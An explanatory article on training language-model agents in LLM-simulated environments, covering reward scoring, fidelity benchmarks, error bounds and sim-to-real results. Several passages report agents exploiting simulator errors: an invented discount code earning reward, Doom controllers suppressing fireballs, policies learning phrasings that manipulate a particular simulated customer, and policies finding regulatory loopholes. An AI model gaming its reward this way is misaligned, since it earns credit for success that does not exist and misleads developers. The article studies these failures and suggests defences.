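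A simulated environment could also combine code with a language model. In a simulated shop, a database could track prices and stock while a language model writes the sellers' messages. Li, Wang and colleagues call this combination underexplored.

### Where the agent's reward comes from

Simia scores each simulated run with o4-mini, the same model that simulated it. In a separate prompt, o4-mini receives the full history and is told to judge whether the agent completed the task, without relying on the agent's own claim that it did. In customer service tasks, the agent gets a reward of 0 if it breaks company policy or formats a tool call incorrectly. DreamGym combines simulation and scoring further by generating the reward in the same output as the final state.

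The total error in the agent's expected return has two parts:

$$J_{\hat P, \hat R}(\pi) - J_{P, R}(\pi) = \underbrace{J_{\hat P, \hat R}(\pi) - J_{\hat P, R}(\pi)}_{\text{wrong scores for simulated runs}} + \underbrace{J_{\hat P, R}(\pi) - J_{P, R}(\pi)}_{\text{wrong responses to actions}}$$

When the same model simulates the environment and scores the runs, one error can affect both. Suppose the simulated shop accepts an invented discount code in 10% of attempts. If a scorer with unrelated errors misses 10% of these cases, only 1% of attempts receive an undeserved reward. But a model that accepts the code when simulating the shop will probably also accept it when scoring the run, so it might miss 90% of the cases. Then 9% of attempts would receive an undeserved reward, and training would increase that share. The success rate measured in the simulator would rise too, so it couldn't reveal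 the problem.

Using a different model as the scorer may not help much if that model reads only the record of the run. The simulated page shows that the shop accepted the code, and no real order exists to check it against. The scorer needs information that the simulator didn't write during the run, such as a list of valid codes or a database that records the actual price.

The Qwen team fixed the correct answers for its fictional search worlds before running any simulation. Its pipeline builds a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, runs a query to get an answer, and then writes a question to match. The correct answer therefore doesn't depend on how the simulator later evaluates the run. For tasks modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, the team instead generated a rubric for each task that describes the required final conditions. The rubric fixes the criteria in advance,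 but whether a run meets them still depends on the simulator's output.

A fixed answer can still leak to the agent. In the search examples used to train Qwen-AgentWorld, the prompt includes the correct answer, to keep the simulated results consistent with it, and an instruction not to reveal it. The model's reasoning often includes a check for leaks. If some still get through, an agent could learn to phrase queries that draw out the answer, a skill that would be useless with a real search engine.

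## Measuring how faithful the simulation is

An agent takes many steps in a simulator, so a developer needs to know how often the simulator gets a step wrong and how much those errors distort a whole run.

### How one-step errors add up

The appendix to the DreamGym paper gives a bound on the gap between a policy's expected return in the simulator and in the real environment. Let $e_R$ be the largest error in the reward for any state and action. Let $e_P$ be the largest error in the next state, measured by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong outcomes. If the real outcome is certain, this is just the chance that the simulator produces something else. For every policy,

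$$\big|J_{P,R}(\pi) - J_{\hat P,\hat R}(\pi)\big| \;\leq\; \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\, e_P}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Reward errors add at most $e_R$ per step, so the first term is proportional to the horizon. A wrong next state can also introduce errors at every later step, so the second term contains the horizon squared.

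Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$, $e_P = 0.05$ and the rewards are perfect. The bound is then $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 / 0.01 = 9$, which guarantees almost nothing because the largest possible return is 10. The DreamGym paper uses the bound to work out when an improvement in the simulator must carry over to the real environment. It subtracts the bound from the simulated gain twice, once for the old policy and once for the new one. Even if the theorem's separate penalty for large policy updates were zero, a simulated gain of 1 would be certain to carry over only if $e_P$ were below 1/360, or about 0.3%.

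Some of this pessimism comes from the proof. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the usual argument adds a fresh error at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-e_P)^t$. With perfect rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is then at most

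$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e_P)},$$

or 3.1 in the example. The standard bound, known as the simulation lemma, gives 4.5. DreamGym's version is twice that because its proof doesn't use the fact that rewards are never negative.

No bound tighter than 3.1 is possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. A similar case would be a website that gives a reward of 1 per step but has a 5% chance at each step of logging the agent out permanently. A simulator that never logs the agent out would predict a return of 10, while the real return is 6.9.

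If an agent gets a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of $T$ steps, the gap is at most $1-(1-e_P)^T$, by the same overlap argument. With a 5% error per step, this bound is 0.40 after 10 steps and 0.79 after 30.

Results in practice can be better than this bound suggests, partly because $e_P$ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those the agent never reaches. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, which uses the average error on the collected data plus a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data. This sum can be much smaller at first, but the second term grows as training changes the policy.

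The other reason is that the bound assumes every error does the most harm possible. If a simulated shop gets one brand name wrong in a list of sneakers, total variation distance counts the entire page as wrong, though the agent may still click the right product. The DreamGym paper argues that a simulator needs correct rewards and consistent transitions, not exact copies of the real pages. That is plausible, but someone still has to decide which differences count as errors before measuring $e_P$.

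### Actions that change something

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, made the first quantitative test of this kind. They recorded 76,369 transitions from 31 text games about everyday science and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. GPT-4 received the rules, the full state and the action, and had to write the next state exactly. When the state changed, its best accuracy was 59.9%. It predicted the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on (77.1% at best), better than what the environment then does by itself, such as the cup under the tap filling with water (49.7%). Many errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. On a sample from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers averaged 80%, while GPT-4 scored 49%.

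Wang and colleagues calculated that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would be right less than 1% of the time after ten steps. This assumes that every error ruins the rest of the run.

An overall score can hide a difference in how well a model predicts steps that change something and steps that don't. In *RLVR-World* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same games scored 63.2% overall, close to GPT-4's 64.8%. The small model did better than GPT-4 when nothing changed (83.7% vs. 73.9%) but worse when something did (33.8% vs. 51.6%).

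*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference in newer models. The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 environments, all software tools that work on stored data. To separate prediction from memory, each prompt includes the tool's code and the complete data as it was before the action. The model writes the tool's reply and a list of changes to the data, and a program compares both with what the real code does.

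In non-thinking mode, the seven frontier models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly left the data unchanged in 99% to 100% of cases where an action failed or had no effect, but updated it correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases where an action changed something. Turning reasoning on narrowed the latter range to 19% to 25%, mostly because the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, improved from 10% to 19%. For actions that changed the data, reasoning helped Gemini write correct replies (86%, up from 73%) but hardly helped it update the data (24%, up from 23%).

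An extended set with 100 samples for each number of changes shows how accuracy falls:

| Changes to the data | Correct data, range over the seven models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The partial recovery at seven changes is probably due to repetitive updates. In the original benchmark, the large updates that models got right were mostly repetitive, such as blocking consecutive dates in a calendar. Updates with five changes more often involved several different objects. For example, verifying a one-time password changes the records of the code, the attempt and the session.

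Exact comparison makes some of these results look worse than they are. All seven models got the time of the password check wrong, because the real tool reads it from the computer's clock. But values like this appear in only about a quarter of the failures on updates with three or more changes.

The most worrying failures for training are the ones the agent can't see. On those larger updates, four of the seven models gave exactly the right reply in at least half of the cases where they got the data wrong. For example, a simulated bank might confirm a transfer but leave the balance unchanged. If the run ends before the agent checks the balance, a scorer that reads only the replies will count the run as a success.

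Models also rejected actions that should have worked. When a tool call submitted three valid wildlife observations, three models rejected the latitudes as invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected the observations as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. An agent trained on such replies could learn to avoid an action that works.

In a real run, the simulator usually has to infer the current state from the history. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,632 items whose prompts contain only the earlier turns and the new action. GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% right, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Averaged over 20 models, accuracy was 43.5% when the action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed an object that the action didn't name. Nearly all the items with such side effects also come from long artificial sequences, so the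 comparison can't separate the difficulty of predicting side effects from that of remembering distant events. On items where the action had a side effect and the event that determined the answer was more than 40 turns back, Astra got 33.5% right, while the median for the other models was 2.2%.

Claude Opus 5.5 came third with 26.4% even though its provider's safeguards blocked 675 of the items, which the ranking counts as failures. It got about 45% of the remaining items right, though those may have been easier. Counting blocked items as failures makes sense for someone choosing a simulator, but it understates how well the model predicts.

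### Scores from a judge

Search results and web pages can differ in many harmless ways, so exact comparison is impractical. The Qwen team's own benchmark, AgentWorldBench, uses a judge instead. The benchmark contains 2,170 steps that agents took in the seven kinds of environment covered by *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The judge compares each predicted response with the real one and scores it on the five criteria used in the simulator's training, from format to overall quality. As in training, some content must match exactly, some only has to be plausible, and values such as process numbers only need the right format and a sensible range.

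The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model had the highest average score, 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. These scores are average marks, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Search was the hardest environment for every model, with a best score of 37.8. A simulator can often work out what a command will print, but it can't deduce what is currently on the web.

The team checked the judge in two ways. In a blind test, candidate judges saw a real and a simulated response in random order and had to pick the real one. The team used the results to improve the judge's prompts and chose GPT-5.2, which was the most accurate. It also had three judges score all the models. Some were stricter than others, but their rankings of the models agreed closely, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The ranking therefore depends little on the choice of judge, although the judges could also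 agree because they share a bias.

Qwen-AgentWorld may also have an advantage on AgentWorldBench, because most of its training reward came from the same kind of judge. It may have learned which outputs such judges score highly as well as how environments behave. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model and Claude Opus 4.8 almost tie on AgentWorldBench, at 56.4 and 56.6. On GlobeBench, where programs grade as many cases as possible, the same two models got 14.5% and 20.0% right. The wider gap only hints at such an advantage, because the benchmarks contain different tasks. The Qwen team's own rule-based checks also supported its main results.

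### Letting the simulation run

None of these tests lets the simulator continue from its own mistakes. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed this by fine-tuning small models as simulators and having seven agents, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, complete tasks in them. They then replayed each agent's actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment from the start. The table gives averages over the agents for a 7-billion-parameter simulator. Besides ALFWorld's household chores, the environments include school science (SciWorld) and generated adventure games (TextWorld).

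| Environment | One-step exact match | Success in the simulator | Success on replay | Success when acting in the real environment | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 98.6% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 0.67 |

If a single error ruined a run, only 3% of ten-step runs would succeed at 70.6% accuracy per step, yet most TextWorld runs worked on replay. Many of the predictions counted as errors probably described the correct state in different words. WebShop had a higher one-step score than TextWorld but a much lower consistency ratio, so the one-step scores rank the two environments in the wrong order.

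The main difficulty in simulating WebShop was its varied search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. A developer who can get real search results but can't let an agent make real purchases could also start the simulation from those results.

The ratio can hide serious errors because it compares totals. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated run, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game. Training in that simulator would also have rewarded the 31% that failed in the real game. The ratio can exceed 1 when an agent happens to do better in the simulation.

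Results also depend on which agents' runs the simulator was trained on. For SciWorld, the researchers compared a simulator trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The mixed training data raised the ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four. Across all four agents missing from the mix, the ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while for the agents in the mix it fell from 0.81 to 0.79. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy often starts out weak and tries actions that an expert never would.

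A developer who has no real environment to replay in can still compare simulators. In *OccuBench* (2026), eight agents attempted the same professional tasks in three simulators. On average, the agents completed 67.9% of tasks when Gemini 3 Flash simulated the environment, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was the best agent in all three simulators, so a strong agent isn't necessarily a good simulator.

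In one task, the agent had to discharge a patient and put another in the vacated room. GPT-5.2, as the simulator, invented two empty rooms, the agent used one, and the run failed. In another task, GPT-5.2 rejected a product return because the 30-day window had expired, though the task's specification didn't include that check. A judge that scored only realism might well have approved these responses. The tasks had probably passed a solvability check with Gemini as the simulator, which would favour Gemini in this comparison.

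### Choosing a measure

Exact match can fail a response for trivial reasons. On failed actions in EnvSimBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed the data wrongly, but only 15% of its replies matched the expected ones, mostly because it returned the bare error message without the structure around it. A judge could overlook the missing structure, but it would still be a problem for software that expects it.

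*RLVR-World* takes a middle course for web pages and compares the list of items that changed. Precision is the share of predicted changes that are right, recall is the share of real changes that the model predicted, and the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If five items changed and the model predicts four changes, three of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the F1 score is 0.67. F1 gives partial credit, but missing the product that the agent needs lowers the score no more than missing a footer link.

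| Measure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the reply | Catches any wrong value the agent would see | Fails harmless wording; misses wrong data behind a correct reply |
| Exact match on the stored data | Catches silent errors | Needs access to the data; fails unpredictable values such as clock times |
| F1 over changed items | Gives partial credit | Treats important and trivial items alike |
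| Judge with the real response | Accepts different wordings | May miss a small but decisive error or reward style |
| Replay in the real environment | Shows which errors affect success | Needs the real environment; covers only the agents tested |

GlobeBench combines a program with a language model judge. The program first scores every prediction that clearly matches or contradicts the real result, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, scores the rest. On 130 borderline examples, Terra agreed with the researchers' provisional verdicts 79.2% of the time, which is a reason to limit how many predictions it judges.

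### A test before training

A developer with some access to the real environment could proceed as follows.

1. Record real transitions from several agents, including weak ones and the policy about to be trained. Keep whole tasks or environments out of the simulator's training data for use in the test.

2. Divide the content of each response into what must match exactly, what must be plausible and what only has to have the right format. Give the simulator clock times and similar values, or leave them out of the comparison.

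3. Report one-step accuracy separately for actions that change nothing, one object, several objects, or objects they don't name. Break the results down again by how far back the relevant event lies.

4. Compare the replies and the stored data separately, and count the cases where the reply is right and the data are wrong. If the simulator keeps no explicit data, follow each change with an action that reads the value back.

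5. Try invalid actions, such as using an invented discount code, along with valid ones that look suspicious. Report how often the simulator wrongly accepts the first kind and wrongly rejects the second.

6. If a judge does the scoring, test it with planted errors. Take a real page, change one price or remove the target product, and check that the score falls.

7. Let agents complete whole runs in the simulator. *Imagine to Act* (2026), which describes an image-based simulator, reports two useful figures at each depth: the share of steps that pass a quality check and the share of runs with no failed step so far. The second can drop a long way even if the first stays level.

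8. Replay the runs in the real environment, and report the share of simulated successes that fail there as well as the consistency ratio. Where a replay is impossible, have people check a sample of the successes.

9. Repeat the test during training with runs from the current policy.

The sample needs to be large. Even 1,000 transitions with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that the average error rate is below about 0.3%. In the earlier example, the DreamGym theorem required roughly that error rate or lower for every state and action, not just on average.

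## Training in the simulation and moving to the real environment

At realistic error rates, the bound in the previous section guarantees almost nothing about how a policy trained in a simulator will perform outside it, so developers have to test the trained agent in the real environment. Some agents trained in a simulator did as well in the real environment as agents trained there from the start. Others had learned winning strategies that worked only in the simulator.

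### Simulated and real training in DreamGym

Chen and colleagues trained agents in one of three ways: on 80,000 transitions from the actual benchmark, in DreamGym's simulator alone, or in the simulator and then on 5,000 transitions from the benchmark. They used three language models as agents and two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO. The table gives the percentage success rates on the actual benchmarks.

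| Benchmark and agent | GRPO, real | GRPO, simulated | GRPO, simulated + 5,000 real | PPO, real | PPO, simulated | PPO, simulated + 5,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama 3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 66.0 |
| WebShop, Llama 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 75.0 | 64.2 | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3B | 65.3 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
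| ALFWorld, Llama 8B | 70.9 | 66.3 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen 7B | 79.8 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 72.7 | 79.9 |
| WebArena, Llama 3B | 7.3 | 13.3 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| WebArena, Llama 8B | 6.1 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| WebArena, Qwen 7B | 6.1 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

On ALFWorld, purely simulated training trailed real training in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. On WebShop, it trailed in four of six, and by 1.7 points on average across all six. On WebArena, it did better in every comparison, averaging 11.8% against 6.4% for real training.

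The paper's text reports success rates above 30% on WebArena for all three agents, but its table lists rates from 9.1% to 14.5%. The best agent completed 24 of the 165 tasks. The 30% probably refers to relative improvement, since even the smallest gain over training in the real environment, from 7.3% to 10.0%, is a 37% relative increase.

The lead on WebArena is partly due to how poorly training in the real environment worked. Agents that had only imitated recorded runs scored 5.5% to 7.3%, so reinforcement learning in the real environment gained them almost nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, too little variety in what the agents tried, and the difficulty of resetting the benchmark. When an agent succeeds 6% of the time, all eight attempts fail in about 61% of GRPO groups, and those groups provide no training signal. DreamGym can generate tasks on which the agent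 sometimes succeeds. On WebArena, simulated training also took a fifth to a third of the time and computation that real training did.

The paper counts simulated training as using no real data. This is true for the agent, but the WebShop simulator learned from 3,600 recorded runs, or very roughly 36,000 transitions at the paper's estimate of ten steps per run. A developer can reuse those recordings for every new agent, but comparing 0 with 80,000 overstates the saving.

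Adding 5,000 real transitions after training in the simulation raised success by an average of 7.7 points on WebShop and 7.0 on ALFWorld, but only 0.4 on WebArena. This combined training beat training on 80,000 real transitions in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the largest of its three losses was 1.2 points. This is the paper's most practically useful result, but the table includes no agent trained on 5,000 real transitions alone, or on recorded runs and then 5,000 real transitions, so it's unclear how much of the benefit required a simulator.

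Some of what the agents learned carried over to other sites. Agents trained in the simulated WebShop did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated recorded WebArena runs, and the same held in the other direction. Neither kind of training helped much with ALFWorld's household chores.

### Telling the simulator what it needs to know

The Qwen team used its larger simulator to train agents for OpenClaw, which had not appeared in the simulator's training data. The team generated 4,000 practice environments from a small number of real runs. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld*, practising in them raised a 35-billion-parameter agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without the special training, simulating the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored lower for fidelity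 on AgentWorldBench, so in this case the more faithful simulator was the better training environment.

For software tools, the results depended heavily on the simulator's prompt. The team tested agents on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and on MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tasks. Both benchmarks run the real software and check the outcome with code.

| Agent | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
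|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| After uncontrolled simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| After controlled simulation | 36.1 | 33.8 |

In the uncontrolled version, the simulator had too little information to give faithful responses. The agent got slightly worse on Tool Decathlon and solved about four more tasks on MCPMark. For the controlled version, the team turned each successful run by a strong agent in real software into a detailed prompt. The prompt specified the tools, hidden facts such as database contents and permissions, the final state that counts as success, and difficulties such as batch operations that partly fail.

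The team attributes the improvement both to better grounding and to practice with these difficulties, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. If grounding accounts for most of the improvement, a developer could get similar results by giving the simulator accurate data and leaving out the artificial errors. The gains were also uneven. The agent scored 17.4% on MCPMark's GitHub tasks and zero on its browser-automation tasks, both before training and after training in either kind of simulation.

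### Practising on invented facts

The Qwen team trained search agents in its fictional worlds, where answering from memory is impossible. One world is a 2029 smartphone market with real brands but invented phone models. The team built 1,000 such worlds and tested the trained agents on WideSearch, whose 200 tasks require filling in tables with facts from the real web.

The 35-billion-parameter agent's F1 score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for individual table cells and from 13.7 to 24.2 for whole rows. A 397-billion-parameter agent started much higher and improved less, from 70.1 to 74.0 for cells and from 45.7 to 51.7 for rows. Neither agent used a real search engine during this training.

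The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 training steps, this agent reached a score of 45.6 for individual cells, against 50.3 for the agent trained in fictional worlds. Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per task. The simulated search results were designed to leave out full answers, so the agent trained on them learned to open more pages, from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent with live search often found enough in the short summaries and reduced its page visits to 1.5.

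This difference makes the comparison hard to interpret. A developer could shorten the summaries from a live search engine in the same way, and the agent might then learn to open pages too. The advantage may therefore come from withholding information rather than from simulation itself. The agent trained in fictional worlds also used more tool calls at test time to reach its higher score, about 7.5 per task compared with 5 for the other agent. The two agents probably practised on different questions, since a live search engine can't answer questions about invented worlds. And one 60-step run per method can't establish which is better after longer training.

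*Qwen-AgentWorld* also describes using the recorded transitions without placing an agent in a simulator. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single environment responses, then tested it directly as an agent. Its WideSearch score for cells rose from 33.4 to 46.2, and it improved on all six other benchmarks, including three in areas that the prediction training did not cover. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

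In one of those tasks, the agent had to configure a mail server that kept rejecting messages because the recipient was unknown. Before the prediction training, the model acted as if the server chose a delivery route before checking the recipient, and kept changing the route until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, so it added the addresses to the list of valid recipients and solved the task. An agent trained only to predict recorded responses has no simulated reward to exploit, although the prediction reward may have flaws.

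### A search engine that gets worse by degrees

*ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used simulated search with real questions. The simulator, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 to 14 billion parameters, writes five short documents for each query. Its prompt contains the question, the correct answer and an instruction to make the documents either useful or noisy. To teach the simulator the difference, the researchers collected results from a real search engine and had a language model label whether each document contained enough information to answer the query.

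During training, the share of queries that receive noisy documents rises. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is 4 by default. If the probability goes from 0 to 0.5, it is only 0.17 halfway through training and 0.30 after three quarters. The agent first learns how to search and answer under easy conditions, and most of the noise comes late.

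A formula computed the reward, so the simulator did not score its own runs. Early experiments rewarded an exact match with the correct answer, and the policy often wrote very long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. Sun and colleagues switched to an F1 score over words, which penalises extra words. They also excluded the simulator's documents from the policy update, so that the policy learned only from text it had written.

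All the trained agents used Google in the test. The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers across seven question sets for a 3-billion-parameter agent, which scored 8.8% before training.

| Search engine during training | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 3B | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Simulator, 7B | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Simulator, 14B | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Google | 32.8% | – |

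Even the 3-billion-parameter simulator without fine-tuning produced 86% of the improvement that training with Google did. Much of what the agent had to learn was probably how to call the tool and use its results, which doesn't require accurate documents.

The largest simulator's advantage over Google came from the schedule for varying the noise probability. When Sun and colleagues fixed that probability at 0.5 during training, the agent scored 32.6%, about the same as when it trained with Google. Across six agents, the method's lead over training with real search ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 points, though it was behind on some sets of questions.

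Because the simulator was given the correct answer, the agent could also have learned to expect helpful documents whatever it searched for. The test with Google would have revealed a serious dependence on such help, and the noisy documents presumably reduced it. But the tests used short factual questions, for which a careless query often works on a real search engine too.

### Winning in the learned world

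*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early, clear example of a policy exploiting its simulator. The agent plays a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The simulator consisted of neural networks trained on 10,000 runs of random play. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. Another predicted a probability distribution for the next picture and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then tested candidate controllers, each with only 1,088 parameters, in the simulator to find a good one.

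In early experiments, controllers found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller could read the predictor's internal state, which made these errors easier to find. A language-model agent normally receives only the simulator's text.

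Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's temperature $\tau$, which controls how random its predictions are. When a model chooses among several outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, changing the temperature replaces them with

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the model gives a fireball a 5% chance at some step when the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 1.15 the chance rises to about 7%, and at 0.1 it falls to about one in six trillion. At 0.1, the monsters in the simulation never fired, whatever the agent did.

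| Temperature | Score in the learned world | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. A developer choosing by simulated score would have picked the controller that did worst in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the learned world was harder than the real one, and the controller trained in it did best in the real game. At 1.30, the learned world was probably too hard to learn from.

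Raising the temperature works best when the simulator assigns some probability to the right outcome. It does little to correct a mistake the simulator makes with high probability. If a simulated shop accepts an invented discount code 95% of the time, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.3 lowers this to about 91%, and the agent can still rely on the code.

### Accurate on recordings and useless for training

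A simulator can predict held-out recordings accurately and still fail as a training environment. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes this failure in simulators of ANYmal D, a walking robot. The researchers trained the simulators on 10,000 recorded moments of movement, none of which included a fall. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately. But when policies trained in the single-network simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. Under actual physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

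The policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded training data than those of a working policy. Recorded runs by a strong language-model agent can have the same gap in coverage, since they contain few refused payments or broken forms. A simulator trained on these runs may let a bad action succeed because it was trained on few failures.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in the same way as Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking, but with a wrong transition function instead of a wrong reward. A simulator $\hat P$ is exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

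$$J_{\hat P}(\pi) < J_{\hat P}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_P(\pi) > J_P(\pi').$$

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Skalse and colleagues could guarantee that some useful proxy reward was unhackable when the set was finite, but no corresponding condition rules out exploitation of a simulator. A weaker definition allows a safe horizon, a number of steps within which a policy can avoid exploitation. As with reward hacking, a reversal can exist without training finding it, but the Doom controllers and the walking robot show that training sometimes does find one.

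### Simulated customers

An agent can exploit a simulated person even when code runs the rest of the environment. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents whose tools operated on a real database. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, simulated only the customer. The reward depended on how closely the database matched a target state, so the agent could not earn it by sounding convincing.

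The researchers compared training with this customer at temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. The low-temperature run earned higher rewards and improved faster. They then tested both policies with GPT-4.1 as the customer. On shopping tasks, the low-temperature policy's score peaked around steps 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The high-temperature policy's score stayed level or kept improving, and eventually overtook the low-temperature policy's. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, neither policy's score declined.

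Zeng and colleagues conclude that the low-temperature policy had learned phrasings that drew useful replies from one model. For example, a certain question might reliably make the simulated customer repeat every detail of an order. They infer this from the scores and don't identify a specific phrasing, but a decline that appears only with the unfamiliar customer fits the explanation well. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated customer, so the experiment tests whether a policy can cope with a different model but doesn't show how either policy would do with people.

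The same caution applies to the paper's main result. Its best agent, trained with the customer at a temperature of 1.0, scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, compared with 40.7% for the original model. Both scores come from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, the model that showed no decline in the other experiment. Many of the competing models in the paper's comparison were tested with GPT-4.1 instead.

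### Whether a policy can predict its simulator

A policy that finds a surprising way to score well may have exploited a real weakness in the environment's rules or merely an error in the simulator. Liu, Mou and colleagues had to distinguish the two in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on actual regulations with known loopholes, and trained a policy to write plans that scored well under the rules. Gemini 3 Flash translated each plan into actions, worked out the consequences and calculated the score.

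To check whether the policy was exploiting Gemini's preferences, the researchers collected 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, in which one plan had earned points and the other had not. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the scoring system would rate higher. It was right 53.7% of the time overall, 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to choose whichever plan it read first.

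The researchers take this as evidence that the policy's strategies target the rules and not the simulator. But a policy can exploit a simulator without being able to predict it, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent whether or not the policy can explain the score. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which had only 1,088 parameters and couldn't answer questions, learned to exploit its simulator by putting out fireballs. The test is therefore some evidence against deliberate exploitation, but little evidence against exploitation that a policy learns without being able to predict the simulator.

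Two other checks address the question more directly. On the 32 historical cases, 90.9% of the discovered strategies matched a loophole that regulators later closed, so most of them exploited weaknesses that existed outside the simulator. Human annotators also checked how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions, and they accepted the translation in 89.8% of their 128 judgements. Where Gemini had recorded at least one action, both annotators accepted the translation in 73.9% of cases. They did not check the predicted consequences or the final scores. Scoring the same plans with a second simulator would be a useful further test.

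### Moving to the real environment

Developers can make exploitation harder by varying the simulator from the start. If they use several language models in turn, a phrasing that works on only one of them receives less reward. Zeng and colleagues also suggest simulating customers with different personalities, who interrupt or make mistakes. The recordings used to build the simulator should include failed runs. It also helps to keep one model out of training and use it for tests, since the decline in *LOGIGEN* was visible only with an unfamiliar customer.

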